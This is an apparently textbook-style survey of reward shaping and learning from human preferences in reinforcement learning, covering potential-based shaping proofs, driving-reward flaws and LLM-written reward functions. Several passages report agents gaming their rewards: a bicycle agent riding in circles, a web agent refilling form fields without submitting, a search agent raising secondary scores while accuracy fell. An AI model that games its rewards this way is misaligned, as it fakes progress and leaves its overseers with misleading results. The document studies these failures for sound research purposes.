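Many algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with all its Q-values at, say, zero, while the other receives none but starts with each Q-value equal to the potential of its state. Wiewiora proved that if the two learners have the same experiences, they change their Q-values by the same amounts at every update. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, as it does in nearly all common methods.

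In the corridor, the second learner starts with Q-values of 0.9 for both moves from square 1. If it tries moving back, it finds the move is worth 0.729, an error of −0.171. The shaped learner's reward for the same move is also −0.171. This kind of shaping therefore amounts to a first guess about values, which experience gradually corrects.

Wiewiora notes that if the initial Q-values are too low, the number of steps a learner needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially. For a small table of states, a designer can fill in the potentials at the start and skip the shaping rewards. A neural network has no such table, so shaping rewards are still useful there.

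Potential-based shaping doesn't ensure fast learning, even when the potentials are the optimal values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used such potentials on a 25 by 25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but failed to learn the task in 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the initial values are too high, every action turns out worse than the agent estimated, including the right one, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps many times. If they are too low, the first action it tries turns out better than estimated, so it keeps repeating that action.

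They address this by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. Since γ is below 1, this shifts the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode by a fixed amount, which the designer can choose to match the initial Q-values. However, it also distorts the reward for the step that ends the episode. In one version of their grid task with a reward of −1 per step, the right constant helped the agent learn very quickly in some runs, but in others it never learned because it kept returning to squares where the time limit had once ended an episode.

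Discounting can also make the shaping reward slightly negative for a step that makes progress. If γ is 0.99 and the current potential is 1, this happens when the step raises the potential by less than about 0.01. These errors cancel over a whole episode but can mislead an agent that hasn't yet learned to look that far ahead.

### Where an episode ends

The proof left a term γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes only if the final state has a potential of zero. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example where it doesn't vanish. An agent in a state with potential 0 can move to either of two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent prefers the state with no reward. In the middle of an episode, the next step's shaping reward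 would cancel most of this bonus, but no step follows a final state. Grześ therefore sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, so that the guarantee holds for episodes of any length.

Whether to set the last potential to zero depends on why the episode stops, which is why the advice here differs from the advice for short horizons. If the task is over, no more rewards are coming and the potential should be zero. If the designer stops counting early only to make learning easier, the last potential represents the rewards still to come and should be kept. Setting it to zero in the corridor would leave a one-step agent in square 1 with no reason to prefer forward over back.

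The zero rule can reward an agent for reaching a bad ending. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no task reward. Their potentials were negative and rose toward zero near the goal. Since the lava had a potential of zero, stepping into it from halfway along the route earned a shaping reward of +0.5, while the best ordinary step earned about +0.12. Stepping into the lava was never optimal, because an agent that reaches the goal collects the same discounted total of shaping rewards plus the task reward, but an untrained agent hasn't learned this yet. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes ended in the lava when the potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, compared with 23% without shaping.

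### Potentials that change and advice in any form

Designers may want to revise a potential during training, for instance as the agent's own value estimates improve. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward is

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where each potential carries the time at which the agent reached that state. The potential it receives on arriving in a state is then the same number that it gives up on leaving, so the terms still cancel. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, however, because no single set of starting values can reproduce a potential that keeps changing.

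Potentials can also depend on actions, which lets a designer recommend an action directly instead of rating the state it leads to. Shaping then lowers each action's Q-value by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. To recover the original optimal policy, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing the actions.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to go further and accept any kind of advice, such as "+1 for moving right or down." Their method learns a second value function from the negative of the advice and uses it as a potential that changes during learning and depends on the action. Once this function has converged, the shaping reward at each step equals the advice. They argued that if the potential starts at zero, nothing needs to be added back to the learned values and the optimal policy doesn't change.

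In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this is wrong. The amount to add back is the potential when the agent chooses an action, which is no longer zero as it was at the start of training. If the agent ends up receiving the advice as a reward at every step, it maximizes the task reward plus the advice, so bad advice can change which policy is best. Behboudian and colleagues derived the missing correction, which restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning.

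A simpler method lets the advice bias the agent's choices early in training and reduces this bias to zero over time. The agent finishes training on the original reward alone, which keeps the original optimum. However, the agent needs enough training once the bias reaches zero to unlearn any bad advice.

### Shaping beyond the potential form

More recent work deals with exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Such a bonus depends on everything the agent has seen so far, so it isn't a function of the current state alone. One way to keep the bonuses from changing which policy is optimal is to give them during an episode and subtract them all at the last step. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested this and related methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. None did better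 than an agent that kept its exploration bonuses and had no such guarantee.

Canceling a bonus with a later deduction is difficult in long episodes, because discounting means the deduction has to be larger than the bonus. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of about 23,000 if the deduction comes 1,000 steps later. The agent then has to learn from a huge, long-delayed penalty, which is the sort of problem shaping was meant to solve.

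Forbes and colleagues' alternative adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best, and only enough to prevent that. The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which no potential-based method allows. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method outperformed both the earlier safe methods and the plain bonus. However, it uses the agent's estimates of the task reward and bonus still to come to determine when to adjust the bonus. The exact guarantee applies to an ideal version that knows these values, and the estimates may be poor early in training.

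Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods whose extra rewards change during training. One question is which guarantees still hold in modern training systems, many of which store old experiences and reuse them. If a stored shaping reward was computed from an outdated potential, it doesn't cancel against one computed from a newer potential. Bahrpeyma considers it unresolved how fast a shaping reward can change without making the learner unstable.

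### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward, so if that reward is wrong, shaping preserves the error. In Knox's driving example, no choice of potential would make the parked car outscore the one that crashes. Faster learning could even do harm because the agent would find the flaw sooner, as with the extra data in the faulty-sensor example. *medR* (2026), which deals with treatment policies learned from clinical data, similarly argues that the guarantee for a reward based only on mortality is valuable only if that reward already defines ideal care.

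The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn quickly or reach the best policy at all. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes using a language model's scores as potentials, notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. When the policy is a neural network, algorithms such as PPO estimate advantages from partial sums of rewards and a second network's value predictions. The potentials cancel exactly only if those predictions account for them, and the shifted values may be harder for the network to learn than the original ones.

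Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential matters, even when the guarantee is the same, using ten runs per condition. On the lava grid, PPO agents without shaping solved 56% of test episodes, averaged over all of training. Agents given a potential based on the shortest path around the lava solved 84%. Those given one based on straight-line distance solved 45%, which was not reliably different from no shaping. The straight line often pointed through the lava, while the shortest path led through the gap that agents had trouble finding.

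Even the better potential sometimes hurt learning. On an easier grid with a wall instead of lava, and with a narrower view, all ten agents without shaping learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did. Those three went around in loops until time ran out. One possible cause was that a negative potential gives agents a small bonus for every step they stand still when γ is below 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized instead, but two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

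### A comparison on a running robot

Most tests of potential-based shaping use small problems like these. Jeon and colleagues tried it on a simulated humanoid robot that learned to run at commanded speeds. The basic reward covered speed, turning, smooth movement and falls. They added three common shaping terms, which favored an upright body, a height of 0.60 meters and symmetrical legs. In the direct version, the robot received these terms as rewards at every step. In the potential-based version, it received only the change in each term from one step to the next.

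The potential-based version learned only slightly faster than the others and ended with slightly more of the basic reward. Its results were more consistent, with a variance of 0.946 across ten runs, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for no shaping. The robots with direct shaping ran at an average height of 0.596 meters, almost exactly the height that the shaping term rewarded, while those with potential-based shaping averaged 0.639 meters. The theory predicts this difference, since a potential can guide the robot toward a height without rewarding it for staying there. But direct shaping also gave the height term twice the weight, so the form of the reward may not explain the whole difference.

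The clearest benefit was that the potential-based terms needed less tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance changed far less with potential-based shaping than with direct shaping, where large weights made the robot pursue the shaping term at the expense of running. Directly rewarding an upright body was especially harmful, because a runner naturally leans and sways.

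The experiment didn't quite meet the conditions of the theorem. Training was unstable with the proper formula, so Jeon and colleagues left out the γ and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the learning algorithm still discounted at 0.99. The two formulas differ by 0.01 × Φ(s′) per step, so in effect the robots also received the direct reward at 1% of its strength. This may have helped correct their gait. Without shaping, the robots ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping fixed this. Even exact potential-based shaping can help training escape a poor gait, though it can't change which gait is best.

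## Shaping rewards without a guarantee

Many designers reward behavior that seems helpful without deriving the reward from a potential function. The added reward changes the task, so the best policy may never complete the original one.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. They rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. As Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

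Suppose the goal is 1,000 meters away, and the agent earns 1 point for each meter it moves closer and loses none for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 meters, it gets 40 meters closer during half of each lap and 40 meters farther away during the other half, so each lap earns 40 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once. The circling agent matches that total after 25 laps and can keep earning points.

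A reward for arriving prevents circling only if it is large enough. A lap is about 126 meters long, so circling earns about 0.32 points per meter. If the agent's planning horizon is 1,000 meters of riding, circling is worth about 320 points. An agent close to the goal would keep circling unless the reward for arriving were larger than that, and a longer horizon would require a larger reward.

A potential difference removes the profit. Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, and leave discounting aside. The agent now gains 40 points on one half of the lap and loses 40 on the other, so a lap earns nothing, while riding straight to the goal still earns 1,000. (With discounting, the theorem described earlier rules out any lasting advantage from circling.)

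Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Moving right, down, left and up returns the agent to the same square with 2 points. At γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth about 50 points, while the bonuses along the direct route are worth just over 30. As training went on, the agent reached the goal less efficiently because it discovered such a cycle and stopped pursuing the goal.

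### A driving reward that favors crashing

A bonus can also do harm without a loop. In Knox's driving example from earlier, four progress points outweigh a crash penalty of 1, so the drive that crashes scores +3, while the parked car scores 0.

Raising the crash penalty to 5 reverses this ranking, because the drive now scores −1, but the standard is still very lax. If a completed trip has eight stretches and earns 8 points, it makes up for eight crashes, so a car that crashes on eight trips out of nine scores as well as a parked one. Moving the break-even point to one crash in 1,000 trips would take a penalty of 7,996. With a penalty that large, a car that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox warns about algorithms that clip rewards to a fixed range, which would discard most of the penalty.

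If the designer regards progress only as a hint, they can solve the problem with a potential that equals the number of stretches covered so far and is zero wherever a drive ends. The crash then cancels all four progress points, and the drive scores −1. Arriving also cancels the progress points, so the designer has to add a separate reward for reaching the destination. This works only if the progress points are not part of the original reward, so the designer first has to decide which rewards describe the goal and which are only hints.

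Few published driving projects made that distinction when Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They found shaping in 13 of the papers. They examined ten in full, usually with the original authors' help, and eight of those ten had shaped rewards. None of the eight stated which rewards were shaping or used a recognized safe shaping method. The review covers research up to about 2020, so it isn't evidence about current driving systems.

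Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison scored a crash higher than staying parked, though one of the seven came from a racing game, where crashes matter less. By a rough estimate, even the stricter of the other two would have rated as acceptable a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

Shaping is not the only cause of these rankings, since a crash penalty can be too small in any reward function. But some of the shaping terms directly discouraged good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also penalizes a car for moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In the racing game, a reward for staying in the center of the track kept the cars from taking the best route.

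### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Most designers train an agent, watch what it does, and adjust the reward until the behavior looks right. All eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. In 2023, Booth, Knox and colleagues reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Trial and error catches obvious failures such as the circling bicycle, which may be why the driving review found none that blatant. But a reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and settings the designer tested it with.

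Booth and colleagues tested this on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. They generated 5,196 reward functions that assign a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained the same algorithm with each one at discount factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99.

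A reward function's rank at one discount factor barely predicted its rank at another, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward function's true score was at least four times as high at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99. A designer who tunes a reward at a short optimization horizon can't assume that it will still work at a longer one. Ranks also correlated weakly across four learning algorithms, between −0.08 and 0.25. These results come from a single toy task, though, and the score counts performance throughout training, so it reflects how fast an agent learned as well as what it learned.

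Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, spend an hour on the same task. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, yet 97% of the participants added shaping. For 53% of participants, the best policy under their final reward function failed in at least some layouts, typically those with food and water in opposite corners.

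Of the 22 participants whose choices allowed a test of overfitting, 15 had tried and abandoned a reward function that clearly outperformed their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Because a better result with one algorithm was enough to count, this figure probably overstates how common overfitting was.

The main cause of the invalid rewards was that participants rated each state by how good it seemed at that moment, while training adds up the rewards of a whole episode. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking looks sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, because that earns a steady 0.3 per step, while walking to the food risks thirst on the way.

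### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as program code. Eureka, an early system of this kind, generated hundreds of candidates, trained agents on them in simulation, and repeatedly improved the best ones. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied why such rewards go wrong. In one of its tasks, an agent in a grid world must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents trained on the task's own reward succeeded 2.3% of the time. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote the reward functions in a single attempt, the average rose to 58.3%, but the results varied enormously from run to run.

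One of the worst failures was a reward function that gave 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty steps added up to a full point, about as much as the agent could get for finishing the task, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. In other cases the language model used the wrong numbers for actions or read data fields that did not exist. Those errors disappeared when the prompt fully described the program's interface.

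To repair the rewards, Wang and colleagues trained an agent for 500 episodes. If it collected a high shaped reward but succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes, the system sent the language model a warning of possible reward hacking and a request for a new version of the reward. After up to three rounds, success on the key-and-door task averaged 97.6%. On a harder task with a corridor, success rose from 31.2% with a single attempt to 86.7%.

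Much of this gain probably came from telling the language model about common mistakes rather than diagnosing its specific mistake. When the model was given only the training scores, it succeeded 68.6% of the time on the first task and 11.5% on the second. A fixed list of common mistakes raised these rates to 87.6% and 70.7%. Specific warnings raised them further, but by too little to distinguish from chance. When the first prompt already contained the same advice, Wang and colleagues found no reliable benefit from repairs in six comparisons, which included the larger models Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

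The warnings were sometimes wrong as well. In a small test on the corridor task, switching off the reward-hacking check raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, apparently because the check had triggered changes to rewards that were working. On two other tasks, agents did best without any shaping.

### Bonuses for an agent's actions

The same kind of bonus is tempting for agents that use websites and other tools. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an agent that must fill in and submit a web form. If filling a field earns a reward on its own, the agent can fill fields repeatedly without submitting the form. At 0.1 points per field and 1 point for a submission, filling fields eleven times earns more than submitting the form.

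Verma presents the form as a design warning rather than a measured result, but reports a similar failure in a real training run. A search agent was trained on a weighted sum of rewards for correct answers, answers based on retrieved documents, and efficient searching. The two secondary scores improved while the share of exactly correct answers fell, and the total reward showed no sign of the problem.

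Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, prove that a bonus for an action pattern can change which action is optimal. They study controllers that decide when a language model should search, draft, check its work or submit. In their proof, the controller chooses once between submitting, which earns a task score of 1, and checking, which earns 0. A bonus of more than 1 for checking makes the worse action optimal. Designers rarely know the gap in task score between two actions, so they will find it hard to choose a bonus small enough to keep the better action optimal.

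Yi and Song instead trained their controller on final task scores and let it learn when checking helps. After training, it checked its work before submitting in 17% of customer-service episodes, up from none, and accuracy rose from 34% to 52%. Forcing a check every time raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The test used just 20 tasks, and the controller also learned other things, but the comparison suggests that checking more often is not valuable in itself.

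### The case for direct bonuses

Direct bonuses remain common because they are easy to write. An expert often knows which action to recommend but not how promising each state is, and a potential can fail to convey that advice. Suppose an expert wants a car to brake in two successive situations and gives braking a potential of 1 in both. Without discounting, the difference between the two potentials is zero, so the car receives no bonus for braking the first time. A direct bonus of 1 for braking rewards the car both times, as the expert intended.

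They also often work. On Wang and colleagues' key-and-door task, handwritten bonuses raised the success rate from 2.3% to 100%. Harutyunyan and colleagues gave an agent balancing a pole on a cart a direct bonus for pushing the cart toward the side where the pole leaned. The bonus did much less harm than on the grid, because repeating the actions that earn it also keeps the pole up. It still changed the optimal behavior, since a perfectly upright pole earns no bonus.

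Shaping rewards are safer when their total is limited. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point, and picking up a key and opening a door earn 0.2 each, but only once. Without discounting, an agent that finishes earns at least 1 point, while one that doesn't earns at most 0.4, so finishing always earns more points. The bonuses may still cause a detour, for instance to fetch a key that the agent doesn't need.

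Sometimes a better algorithm makes the bonus unnecessary. About 20 years after the first bicycle experiments, researchers using newer methods trained an agent to ride to a goal without any shaping.

### Fading the bonus or paying it only on success

A designer can fade out a bonus, like the advice described earlier, by multiplying it by a weight that falls to zero during training. Once the weight reaches zero, riding in circles earns nothing. But if the bonus disappears before the agent has ever reached the goal, the agent must again search for a rare reward. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar approach for driving, in which the crash penalty starts light, so that a poor driver still gets practice, and rises to its full value as the driving improves. Researchers have also tried fading out a language-model judge's scores, in an experiment discussed later.

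Another option is to pay the bonus only when the agent succeeds. For the search agent, Verma replaced the weighted sum with

R = F + F · σ(F) · (secondary rewards)

where F measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and σ(F) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The secondary rewards count for nothing when F is 0, for 31% of their value when F is 0.5, and for 73% when F is 1. Verma reports that this version worked, though the evidence comes from training a small model on limited hardware.

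Giving rewards only when an attempt succeeds loses much of the benefit of early feedback, because the agent gets no credit for progress in a failed attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO compares eight attempts at a time. In more than 99% of these groups, every attempt fails and receives the same reward of zero, so the agent learns nothing from them.

Verma therefore recommends keeping some rewards and penalties active from the start, such as those for valid commands, unsafe actions and repetition. Rewards for progress should depend on a check of the page, such as whether the fields hold the right values, and not on whether the agent clicked on them. Only extras such as a bonus for using fewer steps should wait for success, or for progress that such a check has confirmed. The designer also has to reward each field only once. Otherwise, an agent could fill the same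 field twenty times, submit the form, and collect twenty rewards.

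## Human raters who compare short clips

Designers who add a shaping reward have to write it as a formula or a program. If they can't, they may still recognize good behavior when they see it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a training method based on such judgments. Earlier researchers had trained agents on human comparisons, but on much simpler tasks. Developers of chat assistants later adapted the method, as the next section describes.

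### From comparisons to rewards

The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The rewards come from a reward model, in this case a neural network that assigns a number to each step. Meanwhile, a program picks pairs of 1- to 2-second clips from the agent's recorded behavior and shows them to a rater. The rater chooses the better clip, declares a tie or says they can't tell. The reward model learns from these answers, the agent learns from the updated reward model, and the next clips come from the agent's new behavior.

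Raters judge whole clips, but the agent needs a reward for each step. Christiano and colleagues connected the two by adding up the reward model's numbers over each clip. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

If two clips have equal total rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives the raters' answers a high probability. The model can learn to score single steps because similar steps appear in many clips.

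Raters took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so training an agent took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. On simulated robots, 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Raters could also teach behavior for which no reward function existed. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips.

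Raters in these experiments judged clips much shorter than the horizon over which the agents optimized reward. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. The agents' discount factor of 0.995 gave them a planning horizon of 200 steps, or 5 to 20 seconds. Through reinforcement learning, the agents had to learn how one moment leads to another.

### Why the clips were so short

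Some earlier projects asked people to compare whole trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's behavior. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as one such line of work, using less than 10 times as much human time.

On the robot tasks, agents trained on comparisons of single frames did much worse than agents trained on the same number of comparisons of longer clips. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons in this test, so the gap can't be due to people misreading still images. More likely, each comparison of longer clips carries information about more steps.

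Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Raters needed some time to understand what was going on, and beyond that, their time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The team chose the shortest clip length at which rating time grew this way. This rule makes good use of raters' time but ignores how long an action's consequences take to appear. On the Atari game Qbert, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

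The comparisons also have to continue throughout training. When the reward model learned only from clips recorded at the start, it captured only part of the true reward, and agents exploited the gap. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. An untrained agent misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so the reward model probably learned much more from its clips about losing points than about winning them.

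### What raters count

The formula assumes that a rater considers only the sum of the rewards earned inside the clip, which researchers call the partial return. Raters received a similar instruction: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They were also supposed to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Yet in the racing game Enduro, they tended to favor any progress toward passing another car. This helped because an agent exploring at random rarely passes a car. The agent trained on their judgments outperformed one that a similar algorithm had trained on the game's own score.

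The assumption leaves out where the agent is when a clip ends. For example, an agent in a corridor receives 10 for reaching the goal at the end and nothing before that, and γ is 0.9. Two clips both start three steps from the goal and last two steps. In clip A the agent walks forward and ends up one step from the goal, while in clip B it walks away and ends up five steps from it. Both clips have a partial return of 0, so the formula predicts that raters will choose each one half the time, but most people would choose A.

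Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters judge clips by their regret, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones. If chance plays no part in the environment, the regret of a clip with n steps is

regret = V(start) − [partial return + γⁿ · V(end)]

where V is the value of a state under the best policy. The probability of preferring A is then

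P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret_A − regret_B))

In the corridor, the starting state has a value of 8.1. Clip A ends in a state with a value of 10, which is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 after two steps of discounting, so its regret is 0. Clip B ends in a state with a value of 6.56, so its regret is 2.79. The regret model therefore predicts that 94% of raters will choose A.

Under this model, the feedback covers more than the evaluation window because raters also consider what they expect to happen after it. Knox and colleagues compare two clips. In the first, a car speeds toward a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes such a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, since nothing bad has happened yet, but also the higher regret.

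Knox and colleagues tested both models on people who watched a delivery van move around a grid. The van received a reward of 50 for reaching its destination, a penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep, and a small penalty for each step. The subjects first learned these rewards and practiced driving the van. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more. The regret model also predicted their answers better, with a loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means it gave the actual answers an average probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for partial return.

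The modest gap in prediction mattered most when data was scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the partial-return model. With 180 or more, both always did. However, the team had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without them, its rewards led to worse driving than acting at random.

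The subjects knew exactly what each event was worth, and the grid was small. Raters who can't tell good play from bad can't judge regret accurately. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper, nevertheless avoided short clips when simulating human raters because of this result. It used whole trajectories instead, which made it harder to work out which steps deserved credit.

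A third model drops the comparison with the starting state. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) calls it bootstrapped return: the partial return plus the return that the rater expects after the clip. In the same corridor, the three models can disagree about every pair:

| Two-step clip | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: from 3 steps away to 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
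| B: from 3 steps away to 5 | 0 | 2.79 | 5.31 |
| C: stands still, 1 step away | 0 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| D: from 5 steps away to 3 | 0 | 0 | 6.56 |

A rater who judges by regret prefers D, where the agent made the right moves, while one who judges by bootstrapped return prefers C, where the agent is closer to the goal. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* argues that learning with bootstrapped return is safer when the designer doesn't know which rule raters follow. Given unlimited data, this method recovers the right reward from raters who use either partial or bootstrapped return, even if they are wrong about how the environment works. If raters judge by regret, none of the three models is safe against such mistaken beliefs.

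### When advantage is mistaken for reward

A single step's regret is the negative of its advantage under the best policy. So if raters judge by regret but the system fits the partial-return formula, the reward model learns advantages, and training then sums them as if they were rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

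If the reward model learns the advantages exactly, the mistake is harmless. As with the perfect potential described earlier, the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less. The best policy therefore stays the same at any discount factor, and the agent doesn't need reinforcement learning, since it can take the highest-scoring action in each state.

The two clips in a comparison usually have the same length, so adding a constant to every step's score raises both totals equally and doesn't change which clip the rater is predicted to prefer. The comparisons therefore can't determine the constant, but it matters a great deal if the agent can influence when an episode ends.

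In the corridor with a reward of 10, a step forward has an advantage of 0, and a step back from two steps away from the goal has an advantage of −1.71. Suppose the reward model adds 1 to every score. A round trip of one step forward and one back now earns 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. An agent that doesn't discount can pace back and forth forever, and after 11 round trips it has more than the 3 points it would get by walking three steps to the goal.

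If the reward model subtracts 5 instead, every step scores below zero, and walking three steps to the goal scores −15. Suppose the starting point also has an exit that earns nothing and has an advantage of −8.1. Leaving at once then scores −13.1, which is higher than −15, so the agent leaves. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action in each state would walk to the goal in both cases, because a constant doesn't change the order of the actions.

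One remedy is to include clips that run past the end of an episode, where every further step is worth 0. These clips give the reward model a fixed point of comparison. In tests on 30 small grid worlds, they greatly improved agents that used the learned scores as rewards, though the best score in each state still wasn't exactly 0. Across 1,080 runs, whether any loop had a positive total score was a good predictor of whether using the scores as rewards would help or hurt. Knox and colleagues couldn't predict the direction of the errors, so they advise against using the scores this way.

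After 100,000 comparisons, a standard algorithm learned faster with the learned scores as a shaping reward than with the true reward, but taking the highest-scoring action directly worked better still. All the answers in these tests came from simulated raters who judged purely by regret, so the results show what would happen if people judged that way. They also offer a justification for using γ = 0 when training chat assistants on ratings of single replies, which is correct if the ratings are advantages but strange if they are rewards.

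### Live feedback from a trainer

Some of these problems had appeared earlier in work on agents that learn from live feedback. In TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. TAMER credits each signal to the steps just before it, to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and fits a model of the trainer's feedback. The agent then takes whichever action the model scores highest, so the optimization horizon is a single step (γ = 0).

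Other projects also used low discount factors, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, attributed the need for them to trainers' tendency to give mostly positive feedback. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback, and the other gave equal amounts. Even trainers whose agents could barely clear a line in Tetris gave mostly positive feedback.

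At γ = 0 this does no harm, because only the differences between actions matter. With a longer horizon, an agent may find a loop of states in which the praise outweighs the criticism, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. This is the same problem as the circling bicycle, except that the bonus comes from the trainer's praise. Reaching the goal would end the episode, so the agent would receive no more praise.

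To test this, the pair took models of 19 trainers' feedback from an earlier experiment, in which a simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They then trained new agents on each model at different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible score, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted praise as their driving got worse.

Those trainers had been teaching agents with γ = 0, so they might have given different feedback to an agent that looked further ahead. In a second experiment, new trainers taught a simulated robot to cross a small maze, with a different γ for each group. Success again fell as γ rose. Some trainers adapted by becoming more critical, and one said that the robot responded only to the punishment key. Even so, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one positive circuit.

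The problem largely disappeared when Knox and Stone made the task continuing. The robot returned to the start each time it reached the goal, and the learning algorithm counted the praise that followed as a consequence of getting there, so the goal no longer cut off future praise. Agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 then performed about equally well.

The longer horizon even had an advantage. Among agents that had learned the maze, 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99 could reach the goal from each of ten squares off the usual path. When an obstacle blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another route, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at 0 or 0.7. Apparently, the long-horizon agents had learned something about where the goal was, while the others had mostly learned which moves the trainer liked.

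This success depended on nearly perfect planning in a maze of 30 squares. When the agent mainly updated its estimates for nearby squares, as it would have to in a larger task, it needed a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, up from 70. Unfamiliar squares started with a value of 0, so the squares where it had already received praise looked better.

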